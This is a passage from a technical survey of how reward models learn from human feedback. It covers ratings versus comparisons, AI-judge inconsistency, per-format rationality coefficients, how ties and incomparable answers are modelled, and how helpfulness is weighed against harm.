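*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise finds that how close a pair is affects both an AI judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people. It argues that the pairs that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering an overall ranking. The inconsistency is therefore less of a concern for ranking chatbots than for training, where a reward model often has to distinguish similar answers from the same policy.

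Inconsistent comparisons can explain only part of the disagreement. Reversing the order of the answers changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict on 25% of hard pairs, but its scores failed to match its comparisons on 67.5%. Coarse scores probably account for part of the difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to compare tied answers directly, it almost always picked a winner, and its choices contained information that the scores did not.

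Shifts in judges' criteria also explain some of the inconsistency between the two orders, but not most of it. When Feng and colleagues had judges write down their criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, the inconsistency fell by 16.1%.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave answers extra features that an AI judge liked but that were irrelevant to quality. This flipped about 35% of the judge's comparisons but only 9% of its absolute scores. Noise alone would not consistently favour the answers with the added features. But a coarse score can hide a small change in the judge's opinion, so part of the gap may come from the scale.

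These results suggest that close calls cause most of the disagreement between formats, and different criteria cause some of the rest. Collecting more judgments reduces the noise from close calls, but it can't make two formats agree if they measure different things.

### Collecting both formats from the same people

Most datasets contain either ratings or comparisons, so testing a reward model trained on one against a reward model trained on the other usually also compares different prompts, answers and annotators. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both formats on the same answers. Three to five annotators rated both answers in each pair on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

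The formats agreed closely here, with a correlation of 0.90 between the average preference and the gap in helpfulness ratings. But the people giving preferences had just rated the same two answers side by side, which made it easy to be consistent. The researchers also reduced noise by averaging only the three most similar preferences for each pair.

When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings do. However, the form had no option for a tie, so some of this agreement could be chance. If three annotators chose at random between "slightly better" in either direction, they would all agree a quarter of the time. With four or five annotators, keeping the three most similar judgments would make chance agreement even more likely.

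A better test is whether comparisons improve a reward model already trained on the ratings. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which the model must give the better of two answers a higher score.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
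| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley-Terry on direction only | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley-Terry weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Weighting comparisons by strength added 1.2 points, which brought them level with ratings. Training on ratings first and weighted comparisons second gave the highest score. The researchers raised that score to 94.1 by pushing the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage had moved them.

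These differences are small. Sampling error is about half a point, and the researchers chose which saved version of each model to report partly by its RewardBench score. A control experiment makes the benefit of combining formats more convincing. When Wang and colleagues replaced the real comparisons in the second stage with pairs derived from the ratings, the model scored 92.9, no better than with regression alone. The real comparisons therefore seem to have added information, not just another round of training.

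Real comparisons also worked better than pairs derived from ratings for training a chatbot directly with DPO. On AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge and corrects for length, the starting model scored 38.1%. Training on real comparisons raised this to 40.4%, while training on pairs derived from ratings lowered it to 32.6%. On the harder Arena-Hard test, both trained versions scored below the starting model's 55.7%, with 52.8% for real comparisons and 47.7% for the derived pairs.

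RewardBench tests only whether a model ranks answers to the same prompt correctly, so it doesn't measure the absolute level that ratings supply. The model trained by regression on helpfulness kept that level, with most scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. In the model with the highest benchmark score, the second stage of training improved the ranking but made its scores less meaningful as absolute ratings. Its rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

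### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six feedback formats in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. A program rather than people generated all the feedback, using each environment's true reward and expert policies already trained on that reward.

The researchers generated 10,000 items in each of six formats: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each set. A description gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions. For a correction, an expert policy took over from the start of a 50-step stretch of behaviour, and the researchers kept its version if it earned more reward than the original.

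Comparisons had no general advantage. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions usually produced the best policies, but demonstrations did best in an environment with a swimming robot. Some formats produced policies that matched the expert policies in three environments, but in others, such as one with a four-legged robot, every format produced policies much worse than those trained on the true reward.

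Metz and colleagues then added noise to the rewards used to generate the feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise mostly affected pairs with similar rewards, so the reward model learned mainly from larger differences.

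Even without noise, rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations had a low correlation with the true reward in the walking and swimming tasks. But correlation was a poor guide to how well the trained policy performed. A humanoid robot came close to expert performance despite a poorly correlated reward, and a four-legged robot did badly even though its learned reward correlated strongly with the true one.

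To learn from these corrections, a reward model only has to score the expert's behaviour above the behaviour it replaced. The resulting reward may not reliably rank two clumsy motions, which lowers the correlation, but it can still lead a policy towards the expert's behaviour. Even a reward with a high correlation can be wrong in the few situations that matter most for training.

Combining all six formats gave mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models' predictions, either equally or with more weight on the more certain ones. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single format. For a two-legged walker, it did no better, and sometimes worse, than the average format. Early tests suggested that combining a selection of the formats works better than combining all six.

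The ranking of formats in these experiments may not hold for human feedback. The simulated ratings had none of the calibration problems that human ratings have, and the corrections came from an expert policy that could carry out any motion it chose. A person would need far longer to make 10,000 corrections than 10,000 comparisons, and would struggle to state the average reward for a group of situations.

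Small studies with people show that simulations can miss features of human feedback. Kharyal and colleagues had eight people rate simulated robot motions. They often gave different ratings to motions that earned similar rewards, which a simulated rater would score alike. Policies trained on their ratings did slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ones. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared pairs of robot motions while each motion's true reward was displayed on screen. For some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the motion with the lower reward, because a motion can score well and look clumsy. In a simulation that derives feedback from the true reward, those choices would be errors, although they may have reflected real preferences.

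### Combining formats in one likelihood

Metz and colleagues trained the reward models separately and then averaged their predictions. A learner can instead fit a single reward to all the feedback at once. With Jeon and colleagues' choice formula, it multiplies the probabilities of all the pieces of feedback:

P(θ | all feedback) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ P(cₖ | θ, Cₖ, βₖ),

where cₖ is the kth piece of feedback, Cₖ is its choice set and βₖ is the rationality coefficient for its format. The formula can include very different signals. If someone presses a robot's stop button, for example, the choice set is every moment at which she could have pressed it, and each moment grounds to the part of the motion that comes before it.

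For a chatbot with comparisons and ratings, taking the negative logarithm gives a loss with two parts:

−Σ log σ( β · ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ) + Σ ( s − a − b · r(x, y) )² / (2τ²).

The first sum covers the comparisons and the second covers the ratings. The numbers a and b convert rewards to the rating scale. The developer sets τ, the typical size of a rating error, in advance. A smaller τ gives the ratings more weight, just as a larger β does for comparisons.

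Ratings and comparisons can each supply information the other lacks. If ratings are well calibrated, rating one answer to each prompt sets the reward level for every answer linked to it by comparisons. Comparisons, in turn, can separate answers that got the same rating.

Wang and colleagues instead trained the reward model on ratings first and comparisons second. Reversing the order lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.2, whereas multiplying probabilities gives the same result in any order. They suggest that training on comparisons first had produced rewards far outside the 0-to-4 rating scale, so the second stage began with very large errors.

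Another approach is to convert all feedback into comparisons. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) does this for corrections people make when they step in to correct a robot. The method compares the corrected behaviour with the behaviour it replaced. It also compares stretches of the robot's behaviour from before the correction, because the moment a person steps in is evidence about when the behaviour became unacceptable.

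### A separate β for each format

Earlier work often used one fixed value of β, such as 1, for every format. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that each format needs its own value, because some kinds of feedback are harder to give well. For example, someone may easily see which of two robot motions is better but be unable to steer the robot through either.

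The choice of β matters most when formats conflict. Suppose the learner has two candidate reward functions for the painkiller answers. One rewards accuracy and puts A two points above B, and the other rewards warmth and puts B two points above A. An annotator picks A in a direct comparison, but her separate ratings put B higher. If the learner uses β = 1 for both formats, the evidence cancels out and each reward function has a 50% probability. If it instead uses β = 2 for her comparisons and 0.5 for the order of her ratings, because her comparisons are more reliable, the probability that she cares about accuracy rises to 95%.

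The learner can estimate the relative reliability of two formats from the feedback itself, if both reflect the same reward. Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 88% of comparisons, but rate A higher only 73% of the time when they score the answers separately. The log-odds are about 2 and 1, so β is twice as large for comparisons. The ratio should be the same for other pairs, so an answer that wins 73% of comparisons should get the higher rating about 62% of the time.

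With enough repeated judgments, this can also separate the two explanations for the reversals that Bansal and colleagues found. A noisier format should pull every preference rate towards 50%, but not past it. If most people prefer A in comparisons but most ratings favour B, no pair of positive β values can explain both results. The formats would then reflect different rewards, and multiplying their probabilities would merge two sets of criteria into one.

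Ghosal and colleagues measured β more directly. They gave a person a known reward, such as a preference for squares of a certain colour on a grid, and asked her to give feedback as if that reward were her own. They then chose the β that made her feedback most probable.

Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. If A is two points better than B and an annotator picks B by mistake, the choice formula gives that mistake a probability of 12% with β = 1, but 0.005% with β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 5 will almost rule out the true reward after one such mistake. In general, the probability of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the annotator never makes mistakes, a low β only makes the learner more cautious, because the true reward still fits her choices as well as any other.

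In simulations with noisy feedback, a fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1. It also helped with some systematic errors, such as paying too little attention to later rewards, but not when the simulated person was too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. β is a single number for how reliable someone is overall, so it can't represent every kind of mistaken belief.

### Choosing which format to request

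A learner that knows how reliable each format is can also decide what to ask for next. Ghosal and colleagues choose the question x with the highest expected information gain:

E[ KL( P(θ | c, x) ‖ P(θ) ) ].

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much a response c would change the learner's beliefs. The average weights each response the person might give by how likely the learner thinks it is.

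Suppose again that the accuracy and warmth rewards are equally likely. A comparison of A and B gives an expected 0.47 bits of information if β is 1, while the order of two separate ratings gives 0.16 bits if β is 0.5, so the learner should ask for a comparison. But if both reward functions put A above B by the same amount, neither format would help the learner tell the two functions apart, and it should ask about other answers.

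Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when the person is fairly reliable. A demonstrator chooses from every possible behaviour, but a very noisy one often produces behaviour that fits many reward functions equally well. With a comparison, the learner can pick two options that those reward functions rank differently, so even an unreliable answer helps distinguish between them. This is a reason not to always start with demonstrations and then refine the reward with comparisons, as is common practice.

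A wrong β can make the learner choose the wrong question as well as misinterpret the answer. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stop signals and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed 1 for all three overestimated how much it would learn from demonstrations and underestimated how much it would learn from comparisons. Using the correct values to choose questions greatly improved the result. In another simulation, where the default was too high for every format and demonstrations were the most reliable, the correct values mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing questions.

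Seven people then gave comparisons and demonstrations in a grid navigation task. The researchers used slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which format to request. The study shows the method can work with real people, but its design made the difference between the formats unusually large.

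Ghosal and colleagues did not account for the time and effort each format takes. In the painkiller example, the comparison gives about three times as much information as the two ratings. Asking for the ratings would still be better if the annotator could make both in less than a third of the time the comparison takes.

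## Trade-offs without an agreed exchange rate

Answers A and C about painkillers both give the right doses. A is so short that its point is hard to miss, while C contains warnings that a reader with a health problem might need. An annotator who cares about both brevity and caution may be unable to say which answer is better. Asking her how much brevity she would give up for more caution, as in the work on trade-offs between prompts, does not help here because she has no settled answer.

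### Five reasons for a tie

A tie between A and C, or the same middling score for both, can arise in at least five ways:

| State | What is going on | What would break the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | She values A and C exactly equally | Any improvement to either answer |
| Uncertainty | She thinks one is better but can't tell which, because she doesn't know whether C's warnings are medically relevant | More facts |
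| Vague criteria | The form asks which answer is more "helpful", and she doesn't know whether caution counts | Clearer instructions |
| Disagreement | Half the annotators clearly prefer A and half clearly prefer C | A different mix of annotators |
| Incomparability | She knows the facts and the criteria, but A is neither better than C, nor worse, nor equally good | A large improvement to one answer |

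Many philosophers call options in the last row "incommensurable".

Equal rewards make sense when annotators are indifferent, because it then doesn't matter which answer the policy gives. In the other cases, the developer could do something more useful, such as asking a pharmacist to resolve the uncertainty or rewriting the form to clarify vague criteria. If annotators disagree, the developer has to decide whose view to follow or let users choose.

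Differences in ratings caused by vague criteria are easy to mistake for real disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating questions exposes unstable ratings but won't reveal this problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent. Interviews with annotators could reveal it. Vague criteria and real disagreement can also occur together. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they interact.

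Conflicts like the one between A and C are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after the researchers left out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. The researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs.

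### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use the Small Improvement Argument, named by Ruth Chang, to distinguish incomparability from indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to.

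For the painkiller answers, let A+ be A with one clumsy sentence fixed. Suppose the annotator makes three judgments:

- Neither A nor C is better than the other.
- A+ is better than A.
- A+ is not better than C.

No single score fits all three judgments. The first requires A and C to have the same score, and the second requires A+ to score higher than A. A+ must then score higher than C, which contradicts the third.

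The test rules out indifference, but an annotator who doesn't know whether C's warnings matter could make the same three judgments. To test for incomparability, the developer has to give her the facts and clear criteria first. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that some choices stay hard even then. Wang thinks Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, would still face a hard choice if he could predict exactly what each course would achieve.

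Some philosophers accept the judgments but not the conclusion. *The small improvement argument* (2008) and Gustafsson (2013) both object that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is. It could then be indeterminate, rather than false, that A+ is better than C. Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that such options are comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". These disputes matter less for a reward model, which has to give each answer a definite number. On either view, that number implies more than the annotator's judgments support.

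### Differences too small to notice

A simpler objection is that people miss small differences. In 1967, Rao and Kupper proposed a model in which judges declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below some threshold α. Suppose α is 1, and the annotator's true scores are 5 for A, 5.5 for C and 6.2 for A+. She notices that A+ is better than A, because the gap is 1.2, but she calls C a tie with both, because those gaps are only 0.5 and 0.7. She makes all three judgments in the test even though a single score for each option describes her preferences perfectly.

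Improving both answers can show whether the annotator missed a difference between them or they are incomparable. Let C+ be C with a similar fix worth 1.2 points, for a score of 6.7. C+ beats A by 1.7, so the annotator notices. If her threshold α is fixed and she notices that A+ beats A and that C+ beats C, she must also notice that A+ beats C or that C+ beats A. Otherwise, A+ − C and C+ − A would each be at most α, and their sum at most 2α. But that sum equals (A+ − A) + (C+ − C), which is more than 2α because both gaps are larger than α.

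So if she consistently prefers each improved answer to its original but still sees no winner between A+ and C or between C+ and A, a single score with a fixed threshold can't explain her judgments. But differences could be harder to notice between two unlike answers than between two versions of the same one. Highlighting the changes and giving her plenty of time would make this explanation less likely.

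Developers can also test for incomparability with forced choices, where annotators have no tie button. Suppose annotators choose A over C 50% of the time and A+ over A 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that they will choose A+ over C 75% of the time. If they do so only 50% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three results. This could mean that A and C are incomparable, but pooled choices from people who disagree can also violate the model, so the developer would have to check individual annotators' records before drawing that conclusion.

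### A and C in each format

Suppose one annotator finds A and C incomparable and thinks both are better than B. The formats would record the following:

| Format | What the record holds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forced comparison | A over C, or C over A | Whether she preferred that answer or picked it arbitrarily |
| Comparison with a tie button | A equals C | The reason for the tie |
| Ranking | A, C, B or C, A, B | Whether the order of A and C means anything |
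| Best-of-3 choice | A or C | Whether the other answer was just as defensible, and whether it beats B |
| Price for the better answer | $0 | Whether zero means "equally good" or "no exchange rate" |
| Scalar rating | 5 for both | The brevity and caution behind each number |
| Accuracy label | Both accurate | Brevity and caution |
| Several labels | A: accurate and brief; C: accurate and cautious | How much brevity is worth giving up for caution |
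| Correction | C and a shorter version, C′ | Whether C′ is better than A |

Even when someone makes a clear choice, the developer can't tell from the choice alone how she arrived at it. Wang points out that someone who chose A might have preferred it from the start, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and then talked herself into a preference. The trained policy doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because if it gives A and C equally often, the reason could be incomparability, equality or uncertainty.

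Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, so giving annotators an "incomparable" button may not solve the problem. The small-improvement test is easier for annotators because it uses only ordinary comparisons, but it requires more comparisons.

A conflict like this can also cause the cycles sometimes found in separate comparisons. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), they arise when different qualities dominate different comparisons. For example, let D be an answer of medium length with a few warnings. The annotator might prefer A to D and D to C because the preferred answer is shorter each time, and ignore the small differences in caution. When she compares A with C directly, the difference in caution is too large to ignore, so she chooses C.

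Only a correction can remove the conflict. The annotator could put A's short answer at the top and keep only the warnings that matter. If the result is better than both A and C, the policy can learn to write it without anyone deciding how much caution to trade for brevity.

### How statistical models treat ties

Developers often discard ties. The developers of Llama 3, for example, dropped pairs of similar answers before training with DPO (cited in Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*).

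Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model account for ties. In Rao and Kupper's model, the probability that A wins is σ(d − α), where d is the reward gap and α is the threshold. The probability that C wins is σ(−d − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Davidson's model (1970) makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. It preserves the Bradley-Terry rule that the ratio of A's wins to C's wins depends only on the reward gap.

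The choice between these treatments has large effects. Suppose 12 of 100 annotators prefer A, 8 prefer C and 80 declare a tie. The last column shows how often a policy would give A instead of C after training with λ = 0.1 from a model that favoured neither.

| Treatment of ties | Fitted gap in A's favour | Policy gives A |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 0.41 | 98% |
| Count each as half a win for both | 0.08 | 69% |
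| Rao and Kupper | 0.22 | 90% |
| Davidson | 0.41 | 98% |

Discarding ties makes this pair look identical to one where 60% of annotators chose A and 40% chose C. Davidson's model gives the same gap between A and C here, because its extra parameter for ties accounts for all 80 of them. If that parameter were fixed in advance or shared across many pairs, ties would affect the gap.

Chen and colleagues tested both models on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. With either tie model, adding them did not hurt performance, and the policy stayed closer to its starting point. The models also got better at recognising ties. In one translation test with a weak drift penalty, DPO trained without ties correctly classified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the tied ones. Rao and Kupper's version, trained with ties, got 75% and 72%. However, the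 tied pairs in the translation data were those with nearly equal scores from an automatic quality measure, so these experiments covered only near-equality.

Real ties have more varied causes. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* traced draws more to the question than to how close the two chatbots' ratings were. In its three datasets from Chatbot Arena, 30% to 40% of contests ended in a draw, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a stronger link between closeness and ties. Across pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the tie rate fell as the winner's margin grew, with a correlation of −0.58. Both findings can be true because averaging over hundreds of votes removes most of the variation between questions, which may be what decides whether a single contest ends in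 a draw. Neither result shows how many ties came from trade-offs like the one between A and C.

AI judges and reward models tend to pick a winner even when people see none. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions, even though "tie" included cases where both answers were poor. Zhang and colleagues tested a large public reward model on pairs that most annotators had called ties. On average, it gave the answer it scored higher a 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. The lowest possible value, 50%, would mean a tie.

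Zhang and colleagues found that reward models that learn a range of values for each answer, as in distributional preference learning, were better at distinguishing pairs of answers that people disagreed about from pairs they agreed on. *Judging with Confidence* trains AI judges to predict the share of people who would prefer each answer, so a 50–50 split remains visible. In its experiments, the "people" were personas played by an AI model. A predicted 50% also doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or each person is torn between the answers.

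### Separate judgments for each quality

Developers can ask annotators to rate each quality separately instead of giving one overall verdict. The HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An annotator can then record that A is brief and C is thorough without deciding whether brevity or thoroughness matters more.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) splits comparisons in the same way. Annotators judged which answer was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they made a single combined judgment. The gap may arise partly because people disagree about how to weigh the two qualities, though the separate questions may also be easier.

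*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains what happens next. The helpfulness judgments train a reward model r, and the harm judgments train a cost model c. The policy then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a cap t:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ t.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) includes the usual drift penalty in this objective as well.

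A cap makes sense only if the cost has a meaningful level, which comparisons alone don't provide. According to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), the data therefore also include a safe or unsafe label for each answer.

### Where the exchange rate goes

Scoring helpfulness and risk separately postpones the trade-off until someone combines the scores. Suppose a detailed answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for risk, and a guarded answer scores 5 and 1. If the reward is helpfulness minus w times risk, the detailed answer gets 8 − 4w and the guarded one gets 5 − w. Raising w above 1 switches the higher reward from the detailed answer to the guarded one. The developer would still have to choose w even if both qualities were measured perfectly.

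Safe RLHF replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier that changes during training, rising when average harm is above a cap and falling when it is below. With the same two answers, a cap of 2 and no drift penalty, the policy does best by giving the detailed answer a third of the time, which makes average harm exactly 2 and average helpfulness 6. For the policy to mix the answers, their combined rewards must be equal, so the multiplier has to be 1, the weight at which the higher-scoring answer changes. Raising the cap to 3 would let the policy give the detailed answer two-thirds of the time. Whoever chooses the cap therefore decides how much harm to accept for more helpfulness, even without setting an exchange rate directly.

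A cap on average harm also allows a dangerous answer to one prompt if the answers to others are safe enough. Two later methods change other parts of the scheme. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a guarantee that the trained chatbot will meet the cap with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* makes the trade-off while the chatbot writes, without retraining it. With both methods, someone must still decide how much harm is acceptable.

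The rubrics that spread as a source of rewards in 2025 and 2026 make the weights easier to see. In the earlier painkiller rubric, the answers tied because each failed one equally weighted criterion: A failed on tone, B on the dose and C on a prompt opening. Raising the weight on correct doses to 5 puts B last with 2 points, while A and C still tie at 6. Which of them wins depends on whether the rubric gives more weight to a prompt opening or to a friendly tone.

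### Who sets the weights

The developer usually chooses the weights or the cap. Annotators also influence the trade-off when they give an overall verdict, but each uses her own weights and the record doesn't show them.

Developers can also fit the weights statistically. The search study by Schmidt and colleagues weighted each of five yes-or-no criteria by how sharply it separated better documents from worse ones. Being on the right topic got a weight of 1.17, and treating the topic in depth got 0.69. These weights measure how informative a criterion is, not how much anyone cares about it. So a criterion about wrong doses could get a low weight if an AI judge answered it unreliably.

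The exact rubric made little difference in that study. Schmidt and colleagues tried fifteen variants on two sets of search queries. A variant reversed a clear difference between two search systems only if it ignored the query or its criteria were all about equally demanding. This is probably because judgments on the different criteria tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of about 0.6. An answer that is better on every criterion wins under any positive weights. A and C have opposite strengths, so we can infer little about them from this result.

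The evidence from chatbots is more limited. In Safe RLHF's GPT-4 evaluations, the policy trained on combined judgments became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the policy trained on separate judgments. On HelpSteer2, however, a reward model trained on all five ratings performed no better than one trained on helpfulness alone. Separate ratings seem most useful when the qualities conflict and the developer wants to control the balance between them.

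Wang suggests scoring answers with several sets of weights, each of which a reasonable person could hold. If the same answer scores higher under every set, the system treats it as better. If the results conflict, it treats the choice as hard. For example, the detailed answer scores higher when risk has a weight of 0.8, but the guarded one scores higher when the weight is 1.2. Raising the detailed answer's helpfulness from 8 to 8.3 doesn't change this, which is the result that incomparable options should give in the small-improvement test. Raising it to 8.7 makes the detailed answer score higher under both weights. Wang has not tested the idea, and someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable.

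### Whether one score can represent what people value

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences do not fully capture what people value. People build their preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty. A preference records the result without the reasons, so it gives little guidance about new situations. A reward function adds the assumption that people can always trade their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is false for some choices, such as whether to stay in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty or move to a secure country without political freedom. They also cite experiments that found people could not always make such trade-offs.

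Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that values such as liberty and equality have no correct weights, so any weighted sum of them is arbitrary. That seems too strong as a criticism of every reward function. Brevity may have no uniquely correct weight, but a weight is plainly bad if it makes a shorter answer with a wrong dose score higher than a longer, correct one.

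Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept single scores in narrow settings where people know how to balance their values, such as homework help, where they can weigh correctness against length. For broader systems, they suggest learning a separate reward for each value and setting the weights by context, such as through a mode the user selects. A nurse could then get A and a worried patient C. In the longer term, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. Wang replies that these standards can conflict too. A good assistant should be both clear and careful, which brings back the original problem of choosing between A and C.

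The main defence of a single score is that the policy has to give some answer. If A and C are incomparable, giving either one can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the economist Amartya Sen the view that a justified choice need not be the best, as long as no alternative is better. A single score also prevents a series of acceptable changes from making the answer worse overall. Without one, a developer who accepts any change that isn't a step down could replace A+ with C and later replace C with A, which is worse than A+. With a single score, if no change lowers the score, the final answer can't score lower than the original.

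But having to choose doesn't require training the policy as if one answer were better. In the example with 80 ties, a small imbalance among the other 20 annotators led to a policy that gave A 98% of the time. The developer could instead keep the starting model's mix of A and C, or train the policy to ask whether the user has any health problems. Wang notes that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice back to its driver, but a chatbot often has time to ask a question. Current evaluations can discourage such questions. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges marked chatbots down for asking users to clarify an ambiguous request, even where people disagreed about which response was better.
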